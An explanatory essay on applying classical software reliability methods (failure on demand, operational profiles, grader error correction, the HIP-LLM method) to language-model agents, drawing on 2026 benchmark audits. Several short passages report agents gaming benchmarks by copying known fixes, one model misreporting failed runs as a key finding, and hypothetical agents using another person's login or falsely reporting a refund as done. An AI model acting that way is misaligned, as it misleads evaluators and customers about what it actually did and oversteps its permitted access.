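# Can classical software reliability methods estimate the failure rates of language model agents?

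## What software reliability measures and how agents differ from ordinary programs

Software reliability engineering estimates how often a program will fail in use. Its first statistical models date from the early 1970s, and engineers have since applied its methods to flight-critical avionics and to the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. A language model agent, a much newer kind of software, consists of a language model (a neural network that produces text one word fragment, or token, at a time) and software that runs the model in a loop, so that its output can trigger searches, edit files, send emails or issue refunds. Companies already use agents for work where mistakes cost money, so buyers have reason to want the failure estimates that reliability engineers supply for other software.

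Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a given interval, under given conditions. The American standard definition is nearly the same: the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, applies that definition to language models. The period need not be clock time; Electropedia also allows operating cycles or distance run. But a reliability figure needs a period, because a program with a 99.9% chance of running for an hour without failure has, at the same steady rate, almost no chance of running for a year without failure.

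### Faults, failures and probability

A failure is an occasion on which a system does not deliver the required service, and a fault is a defect in the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two, defined as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the user. The paper also counts it as a failure when a program meets its written specification but the specification was inadequate. This happens constantly with agents, whose specification is often a sentence or two of English.

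The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. In a classic 1984 study, E. N. Adams sorted the faults in nine large IBM software products by how often each would cause a failure. About a third would each cause one roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao (2026) calculates in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

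Software reliability is expressed as a probability even though ordinary software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result every time (National Research Council, *Software Reliability Growth*, 2015). A program therefore either always fails on a given input or never does. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that the uncertainty arises because the assessor doesn't know which inputs trigger the faults (anyone who knew could fix them) or which inputs will arrive next. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes the deterministic fault mechanism from the uncertain failure process that users experience.

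The mathematics is short. Call one complete request for service a demand; it might be one support conversation or one coding task. Let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) equal 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, p, is then the sum over all possible demands:

p = Σ Q(x) · F(x)

Nobody knows which demand will come next, so p is a probability. Engineers have to estimate it from tests instead of computing it because F is also unknown.

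Suppose an invoicing program gets the tax wrong on every foreign-currency invoice and handles all others correctly. Then p is 20% for an exporter that issues one in five invoices in a foreign currency and 0.02% for a shop that issues one in 5,000, even though both run the same code. Littlewood therefore treats reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment, and observes that the reliability of one operating system can differ greatly between sites. Engineers call the distribution Q the operational profile.

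If N demands are independent draws from Q and the program does not change in the meantime, the chance that none of them ends in failure is (1 − p)^N. Even if an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks, its chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is only 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a customer who gives it 100 tasks will more likely than not see at least one failure. For a 90% chance of no failures, p must be about 0.1%.

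Some systems, such as flight-control software, run continuously and have no separate demands to count. Engineers give these systems a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour or other unit of exposure. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), the continuous counterpart of (1 − p)^N. Littlewood cites a requirement of each type. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to achieve 10^-3 failures per demand, and aircraft flight control may have to achieve 10^-9 per flight hour. Because the units differ, comparing the two requires knowing how often demands occur. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, 10^-3 per demand comes to one failure in a thousand years, or about 10^-7 per hour.

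(There is a trap in the vocabulary. The safety standard IEC 61508 has a quantity called the "average probability of dangerous failure on demand", and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that it is not the p defined above. The standard's quantity concerns how much of the time a safety function is unavailable. A program that always responds, and sometimes responds wrongly, can score zero on it.)

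Both kinds of measure make sense for agents. For example, a support agent with a p of 1% that handles 40 conversations an hour fails 0.4 times an hour on average. If traffic doubles, the hourly figure doubles even though the agent is no worse. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also mentions task-hours and tool calls as units of exposure. Sellers have an incentive to report failures per tool call, since one task can involve dozens of calls and the rate per call will look far smaller than the rate per task.

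### What an agent adds

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, the software that calls the model in a loop. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the record so far, which contains the instructions, the task, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls. The model returns text, which may include a tool call. The scaffold runs any tool called, adds the result to the record and repeats the process until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a step limit. The agent's configuration consists of its model, prompts, sampling settings, tools, retrieval sources and permissions.

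Randomness enters this loop in several ways, starting with how tokens are chosen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, output varies between runs because floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can slightly shift the computed probabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running three open models on 500 software repair tasks, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature 0, one model (Qwen3-32B) solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

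The tools and web pages an agent uses also change. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments. Three trials of it at temperature 0 succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of the same 112 tasks. The paper lists network delays, varying responses from outside services and fluctuations in the model's output as possible causes, but does not separate the effects of the outside services and network from those of the model. The changes are larger over longer periods. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that real data sources change their formatting without warning, which can silently break an agent that relied on the old format.

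An agent's earlier steps also become input to its later ones. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that a single divergent tool call redirects the rest of the run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the model's contribution to this divergence by giving agents simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Six models attempted each of 19 office-type tasks ten times at temperature 1. The runs still diverged, and 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps.

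All this changes one term in the formula for p. F(x) was either 0 or 1. For an agent, a more suitable term is θ(x), the probability of failing on demand x, which can lie anywhere in between:

p = Σ Q(x) · θ(x)

In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, agents solved some tasks on some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview, under one of the scaffolds, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all of five attempts. For a deterministic program the two figures would be equal. For an agent, a single successful rerun doesn't show that a repair worked, since the agent might have succeeded on that attempt without it. The scores themselves are dated because they come from open models of 2025.

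The failure probability p is still meaningful for agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it as the probability that an agent fails on a demand drawn from a given subdomain, and estimates it with standard Bayesian methods. Ordinary software was never perfectly repeatable either. Littlewood mentions failures that engineers struggle to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer were doing.

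An agent can behave differently from run to run and still succeed. In Yagubyan's experiment, the final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time, yet 77.1% of runs were correct. Differences in the details of tool calls, such as the wording of a search, had no detectable relation to success, but differences in which tools the agent called were related to it. Models were correct 90.2% of the time on the tasks where they kept most closely to one sequence of tools, and 61.2% of the time on the rest.

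### What the classical methods assume

The harder questions are about the assumptions an assessor must make to estimate p from test results, or to draw conclusions from p about future use. Five assumptions matter most.

1. Failure is definable, and somebody can tell when it has happened. An agent's output may be partly right, or right for one customer and wrong for another, and the person or model judging it makes mistakes too.
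2. The pattern of use is known. Tests estimate p only if they resemble the demands that will actually arrive, or if the assessor can correct for the difference.
3. The configuration stays put. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change of prompt, model or tool calls for retesting whatever it affects. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a history of failures and fixes, drop this assumption and rely on the past trend continuing.
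4. Test results are independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses which share users, documents or server conditions can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.
5. Redundant parts fail independently. If two systems each fail on 1% of demands, and independently, both fail together on 0.01%. If they fail on the same demands, the second system adds nothing. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

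These assumptions caused problems long before language models. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that no existing technique could use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

### Whether the classical definition transfers

Researchers disagree about whether the classical definition of reliability applies to agents at all, or whether agents only fit these assumptions poorly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it does not apply, because it requires a well-defined failure, an operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions, and agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach the correct outcome by an unsafe route, or return an acceptable-looking result that violates an unwritten constraint. It can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so "there is no fixed demand distribution against which to integrate a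 failure rate". Its operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, the data and users' habits.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose measuring behaviour directly, with twelve metrics. Some measure how often repeated runs of a task agree, and others measure how much accuracy drops when a tool times out or someone rewords the request. They offer the metrics as a working substitute rather than a new definition, and note that software reliability engineering began with defect counts and developed its formal models later.

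Zhao thinks the definition of reliability can stay as it is, because a language model is still software and the question is still how likely the service is to meet stated requirements in its intended use. He compares five estimation problems, from coin tosses through safety-critical software and self-driving cars to language model services, and finds that the modelling gets harder but reliability keeps the same meaning. His comparison treats nearly everything on Rabanser and colleagues' list as a decision that the assessor has to make and defend. When the pattern of use is open-ended, he would narrow the claim to specified users, one kind of conversation and one version of the service. If the data cannot support even that, he would have the assessor give a conservative bound or say that the claim is unsupported. Pan and colleagues' view is closer to Zhao's. They keep the established methods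 but reinterpret what counts as the required function, a unit of exposure and a repair.

The two camps partly agree. Rabanser and colleagues eventually want formal definitions of failure and operating conditions, and say they differ from a purely formal approach over the order of the steps. Zhao is writing about language model services, and he concedes that a full framework for agents does not exist yet. Such a framework would have to cover the state of the environment, the available tools, the agent's permissions and when humans step in, which is much of what Rabanser and colleagues say is missing.

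The main difficulty is probably estimating Q, the distribution of demands. Zhao's running example is a support service that answers billing questions from approved documents and cannot change anyone's account. Its operator has records of past conversations and could plausibly use them to estimate how often each kind of question arrives. Estimating Q is harder for an agent with a web browser and a general brief. An assessor can always make a claim about one part of the agent's use, but that claim doesn't cover the rest, which may be most of what the customer wanted the agent for. Zhao would count his approach as successful if its usage profiles predicted failures in later operation, but nobody has yet validated the whole framework that way.

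## Deciding what counts as an agent failure

The formula for p, the probability of failure on demand, contains θ(x), an agent's chance of failing on demand x. Measuring θ(x) requires first deciding which outcomes count as failures, and the same agent runs can give very different failure rates depending on that decision.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports grades for slightly earlier models, where a grade is the share of checklist items that an output meets. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an average grade of 65%. Epoch would hand a task over to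 AI only at 100%, and it would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

For those two models, the failure rate is 100% if a failure is an output that Epoch could not use as delivered, and about 35% if a failure is an unmet checklist item. With an average score of 65%, the share of tasks that pass could be anywhere from zero, if every output has some flaw, to 65%, if that many outputs are perfect and the rest score zero. The failure rate also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-drawing task because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time.

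### Outcomes that are hard to classify

An agent can reach the right result through a forbidden action. If a support agent refunds the correct amount using a manager's login, the customer is satisfied, but the company would call it a failure. Pan and colleagues therefore want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes, including unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong outcomes. They also count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This criterion is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached the answer.

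Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent's action was forbidden. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped it after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that the coding firm Cursor found retrieved fixes in 63% of the successful runs of one model, Opus 4.8 Max. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could evidently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix. Copying makes the benchmark a worse measure of problem-solving skill, but a customer with a broken program may be glad that the agent found a known fix.

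Agents also return plausible work that breaks an unstated requirement. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Most researchers would call that a failure whatever the instructions said about token budgets. But an assessor can also fail an agent for missing a requirement it could not have guessed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. A sensible rule is to enforce an unstated requirement only if a competent person could have inferred it, although people will disagree about borderline cases.

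The assessor also needs a rule for refusals and escalations. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a human. Under this rule alone, an agent that escalated everything would have a perfect record, so the assessor should also report the escalation rate or count needless escalations as minor failures. Counting every refusal as a failure, however, rewards guessing. Zhao cites a comparison of three model families in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

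Partial completion is common in longer work. Scale AI analysed failed submissions to the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, and found that 35.7% included incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as truncated videos. Those agents were from 2025, and newer ones do much better on the index. Half a video may be worthless, but nine correct invoices out of ten may be nearly as useful as all ten if the agent reports which one is missing. Conversations raise a similar problem when the customer leaves before the end. Zhao proposes that the assessor decide in advance how to classify unfinished conversations, to avoid the temptation to drop them from the data, including those where the customer gave up in frustration.

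### Severity classes

An assessor can record all these outcomes and grade them by severity. In Zhao's billing support example, the operator accepts the service only with 95% confidence that the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5%. Such failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that a dispute is resolved. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 conversations to show how a full scale might work.

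| Severity | Example | Conversations | Failure rate if this class and all worse ones count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct but awkwardly worded answer | 60 | 9.5% |
| 2 | Unresolved request or needless escalation | 25 | 3.5% |
| 3 | Materially wrong billing advice | 8 | 1.0% |
| 4 | Disclosure of another customer's account details | 2 | 0.2% |

The same service has a failure rate of 9.5% or 0.2%, depending on how severe an event must be for the operator to count it as a failure. Operators should class each run by its worst event, so that a correct refund made with somebody else's login still counts as serious. Averaging the classes into a single score would repeat the problem with Epoch's 65%, because enough well-worded answers could offset a privacy breach.

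Pan and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise in a technical component, the agent's loop, its conduct, or the network and governance around it. Their scheme helps engineers find causes, but an assessor still needs severity classes to decide which failures count toward the failure rate.

### Errors in the oracle

Engineers use the term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether an outcome meets the definition of failure. For an agent, the oracle may be a test script, a human reviewer or another language model acting as a judge, and any of them can be wrong.

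Let d be the probability that the oracle flags a real failure, and let f be the probability that it flags a success by mistake. Real failures that the oracle catches make up a share pd of all outcomes, and false alarms make up (1 − p)f. The observed failure rate, q, is their sum:

q = pd + (1 − p)f

If an agent fails on 0.5% of demands, and the oracle flags 90% of failures (d = 0.9) and 1% of successes (f = 1%), then the flagged rate q is 0.45% + 0.995%, or about 1.4%. This is nearly three times the true failure rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged outcomes are successes.

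If the assessor knows d and f, the error is easy to undo. The equation rearranges to q = f + p(d − f), and therefore

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it returns the true rate of 0.5% only because the assessor has the exact value of f. If the assessor believed that f was 1.5%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, and at 0.5% it would be 1.06%, about twice the true rate.

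The correction is unstable here because q − f is a small difference between two larger numbers. A small error in f changes the estimate of p by (1 − p)/(d − f) times as much, which is about 1.1 times in the example. That multiplier hardly depends on p, so as p shrinks, the error stays about the same size and becomes larger relative to p. When p is below f, an assessor who knows f only to within 50% can be wrong about p by more than 50%. Errors in d matter much less, since taking d as 0.8 instead of 0.9 only moves the estimate from 0.50% to 0.56%.

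For an agent that fails on 20% of demands, the same half-point mistake about f shifts the estimate by less than half a point, which hardly matters. The correction therefore works well only for agents that fail often. Measuring f to within a quarter of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 known successes.

### How often benchmark graders are wrong

Many published success rates for agents come from benchmarks with automated graders, and audits in 2026 found that some of these graders make far more mistakes than the oracle in the example. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), agent benchmarks are especially prone to this because faults can occur in the instructions, the reference program, the grading logic and the environment, and in how they interact.

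OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that grades agents by running hidden tests on their code. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI reports material flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required particular implementation details. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. If the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

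OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so they must have passed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they also include tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass.

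To estimate d and f, an auditor has to compare the grader's verdicts with a better judgement of the same runs, because a count of broken tasks doesn't give either rate. The company Datacurve did this for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with three runs by each of ten model configurations. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. In the notation above, d is 91.5% and f is 24%, so an agent that never failed would appear to fail on about a quarter of tasks. For another benchmark, DeepSWE, the two error rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Even with that grader, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would appear to fail 1.6% of the time. Datacurve used a model judge as its reference, so these figures include that judge's mistakes.

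Graders also make mistakes outside coding. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full records of 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including the retail part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%. Some graders compared the final state of a database with a single expected state, so they failed agents that reached an acceptable alternative. Graders also passed some incomplete or incorrect work.

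In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). This is the share of alarms that were false, not f, which is the share of successes that set off an alarm. They did not audit recorded successes, so their data can't be used to estimate d or f. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose graders check records in business software, but a sample this small is compatible with an error rate above 10%.

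About a third of the wrong verdicts came from broken tasks, including one where the agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Excluding such failures, as this kind of audit does, is fair when comparing models. But a customer whose agent gets stuck at a CAPTCHA has not received the service, so a reliability estimate should count that failure if the intended use includes websites with CAPTCHAs.

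Some labels are much more accurate. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 generated and filtered records of agent behaviour. Two reviewers checked whether each record was safe or unsafe and changed only five of the original labels. If the reviewers were right, the original labels missed 1 of 497 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 4 of 503 safe ones, so f is 0.8%. However, the reviewers were members of the author team, and even this f is above the 0.5% failure rate in the example.

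### Language models as judges

A language model judge is cheaper than expert review and more flexible than a script, but its judgments can vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one unchanged setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark scored by a model judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

Models are getting much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on policy research papers. Early reasoning models caught about 30% of errors, and by July 2026 the best model caught 99% in papers with a single error. These figures measure d, but f matters more for a reliable agent, and a judge that catches every error can still raise too many false alarms. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2,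 another agent benchmark, had proposed independently. Under strict matching, the auditor found 66.7% of the known problems, and 58.3% of its findings matched one. Some of the unmatched findings may be real problems that the maintainers missed.

Developers often summarise a judge's quality as its rate of agreement with humans. Vaghasiya and colleagues, for example, report 95.5% agreement for their own grader, which checks facts with scripts and uses a model only for matters such as tone. That is a good result for comparing models that fail often. But if an agent fails 0.5% of the time, a judge that passed every run would agree with a perfect expert on 99.5% of runs while detecting no failures, so an assessor needs to know d and f separately.

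### What expert review can repair

Experts can check a random subset of outcomes, which must include both outcomes the oracle passed and outcomes it flagged. The assessor can then estimate p without the unstable division. The estimate is the observed rate q times the share of flagged outcomes that experts confirm as failures, plus (1 − q) times the share of passed outcomes that experts find to be failures.

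In the running example, 2,000 conversations would produce about 29 flagged outcomes, of which 9 would be real failures. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed about 10.8 minutes per run, so checking all 29 would take about five hours and would remove the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because the conversations that the oracle passed would contain only about one. If experts checked 500 of those conversations, they would find no failures more than three quarters of the time. Finding none in 500 also wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 0.6% among the passed conversations, which is larger than p. Checking all 2,000 conversations would take about 360 hours.

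The subset must also cover the different kinds of use. A judge may be accurate in English and poor in another language, so Zhao suggests that experts sample within groups of demands. User complaints can't replace a random sample because people report only some of the failures they notice. If the operator changes the judge or the rubric, the measured failure rate can change even though the service hasn't, so the experts need to check a new subset.

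Expert review cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share with the oracle. Suppose an agent tells one customer in 200 that a refund has gone through when it has not. If the model judge and the experts read only the conversation, both will count it as a success, and the corrected estimate will omit the entire 0.5%. To catch the error, the assessor would have to check the payment records. Adding more judges doesn't help if they make the same mistake, which is likely when they run on similar models. As Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot expose a shared bias. Scripts can share mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced errors shared by the procedure that generated a benchmark's reference answers and the replay used to check them.

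## How operational profiles turn test results into a failure rate

An agent's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how unevenly agents perform at the many tasks the company's researchers give them. OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Of all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October.

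Suppose a team gives agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks, with four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task. At OpenAI's rates, the agents would succeed 68% of the time (0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%), which is well above the overall figure of 46%. For a team with the opposite ratio, the success rate would be 36%, which is below the overall figure.

The weights in these sums are a simple operational profile, the Q in the formula for p. That formula runs over every possible demand, which nobody can test, so assessors group similar demands into categories. If category j makes up a share Q_j of use, and the agent fails on a fraction θ_j of it, then

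p = Σ Q_j · θ_j

### Musa's method

The standard procedure for finding the Q_j comes from John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who described it in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, break it into five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that can start an operation. This includes groups of users, administrators and other computer systems.
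2. List the operations that each of them starts. An operation is a major task that ends with the system ready for the next one, so for an agent it corresponds to a type of demand.
3. Ask an expert on each group to check the list for gaps.
4. Estimate how often each operation occurs. System logs and records from an earlier release are the best sources, and expert guesses are the last resort.
5. Divide each rate by the total, which gives the probability that the next operation is of that type.

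Musa and Williams expect a list of 20 to several hundred operations, at about half an hour of staff time for each.

*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives an operational profile for a call-forwarding service, adapted from an AT&T project. Fax calls make up 15% of operations, entering phone numbers 10%, and recovery from a hardware failure one in a million, so the testers gave 15% of their test cases to fax calls. When all the tests follow the profile, the share that fail directly estimates p.

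If tests were allocated strictly in proportion to use, even 10,000 tests would probably not include a single case of hardware recovery. Musa therefore also considers how critical each operation is. An agent's operator would have the same reason to run extra tests of account deletion, for example, even if customers rarely ask for it. But then the tests no longer match the profile, so the operator has to weight the results.

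### Fault-finding tests and hard benchmarks

To find faults, testers try whatever seems likely to fail, but to estimate a failure rate they need typical demands, most of which may be dull. Zhao compares fault-finding to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and rate estimation to a driving exam. Testers who provoke 40 failures in 100 attempts have done well at finding faults, but 40% is not an estimate of the failure rate users will experience.

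A profile also helps with fault-finding. Musa and Williams imagine a program with two operations, one of which accounts for 90% of use. Each contains ten faults, and the team has time to fix only ten. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, so the average weighted by use is five. If it fixes nine in the common operation and one in the rare one, the weighted average falls to 1.8.

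Most hard benchmarks resemble fault-finding tests. Their developers favour tasks that current models fail, because a task that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. So it made sense for Epoch AI to drop its chart-drawing task once Claude Fable 5.1 usually succeeded at it. But a company whose staff ask for basic charts every day would need to include that task when estimating the failure rate.

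For this reason, a hard benchmark will usually make an agent look less reliable than it is in ordinary use. It can also make the agent look more reliable than it is, if the benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and working tools while real requests are vague and real tools time out. Zhao argues that a benchmark can still contribute to a reliability estimate if the assessor can justify a link between its tasks and the intended use.

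### Converting one kind of result into the other

Weights can provide part of that link. The table shows invented results for a billing agent whose testers focused on disputes because that was where it failed.

| Category | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a charge | 70% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Checking whether a refund is due | 25% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Disputing a charge | 5% | 300 | 90 | 30% |

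The agent failed 95 of 500 tests, or 19%. Weighted by use, its failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.2%.

Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling. Let T_j be the share of tests in category j. Each test result then gets the weight

w_j = Q_j / T_j

and the estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests. It works because a category supplies failures in proportion to T_j · θ_j, and multiplying by Q_j / T_j turns this into Q_j · θ_j. In the example, the weight is 3.5 for a question about a charge and about 0.08 for a dispute. The single failure among the easy questions therefore counts as much as 42 failed disputes.

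The standard error of the 3.2% estimate, which measures its typical sampling error, is about 0.86 percentage points. Drawing 500 demands at random from actual use would have given 0.79 points, so concentrating on disputes made the estimate slightly less precise. The best split of the 500 tests would have been about 246, 173 and 81, which lowers the error to 0.63 points. Disputes would then get 81 tests instead of 300, which is still three times their share of use. Testers would need rough failure rates from a pilot to find this split.

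Weights can't correct for cases missing from the tests, as Zhao points out. If 10% of the agent's conversations are in a language that the testers never tried, and the 3.2% holds for the rest, then p could be anywhere from 2.9% to 12.9%. The tests within each category also have to be typical of it. If the testers chose the 300 most complicated disputes they could find, the 30% is too high for ordinary disputes, and changing the category's weight won't correct it. This is the main obstacle to reweighting a public benchmark, because its developers chose the tasks by judgement and nobody knows how likely each task was to be included.

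### HIP-LLM

The weighted sum is a single number that doesn't account for categories with few tests or for what the assessor already believed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a method that accounts for both. It divides the model's use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It estimates the probability of success in each subdomain, and the failure probability is one minus that.

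The estimate combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that represents the assessor's beliefs before testing. All subdomains in a domain share a prior with mean μ and strength ν, where ν works like a number of earlier tests. For given values of μ and ν, after C successes in N tests, the expected probability of success is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

With μ at 85% and ν at 30, five successes in five tests give an estimate of 87%, and 500 successes in 500 tests give 99%. A small sample changes the estimate only a little. HIP-LLM also uses the test results to revise μ and ν, so good results in data science raise the estimate for basic Python, but it treats separate domains as independent.

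It then uses the profile to weight the subdomain figures into a figure for each domain, and the domain figures into an overall figure. To find the chance of n successes in a row, it raises the overall success probability to the power n and averages over the remaining uncertainty.

HIP-LLM is "imprecise" in that it uses a range of priors, because few assessors could defend a single exact one. An assessor might say that reliability in a domain is probably between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 earlier observations. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors within these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope.

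For example, suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. With a standard prior, Beta(2, 2), the expected probability of heads is 36%. If each of the two numbers in the prior can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the expected probability ranges from 29% to 43%. The paper gives 31% to 38%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range shrinks to 30.0% to 30.2%, because the data outweigh any prior in the set.

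Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, GPT-4o, scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high school level. If 80% of a user's questions resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H, the model's overall success rate is 83.8%. With the proportions reversed, it is 62.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so its overall rate moves only from 88.8% to 85.2%. A profile matters most for a model with uneven abilities. (Elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, which doesn't fit a score of 55.2%, so that score may be a mistake. The arithmetic still shows how the weights act.)

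The profiles in this example are hypothetical. For their main results, the researchers weighted each dataset by its size, which made reasoning 85% of use and coding 15%. They say such weights are unsuitable for a real deployment. They also ran simulations in which the true reliability was 58.6%. With the larger samples, HIP-LLM's median estimates were within 0.06 percentage points of that value under a profile based on dataset size, but 0.63 to 0.76 points off under the true profile. Some of the published medians also fall outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the simulations are poor evidence about how much an accurate profile helps.

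HIP-LLM's most important limit for agents is its assumption that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers say that agentic workflows whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools require a different model. As a way around this, they suggest treating a whole sequence of dependent steps as one trial that succeeds or fails, as reactor engineers already do. This would work for a coding agent that starts each task from a clean copy of the project, but not for an assistant that keeps notes about its user for months, because a false note could spoil many later tasks.

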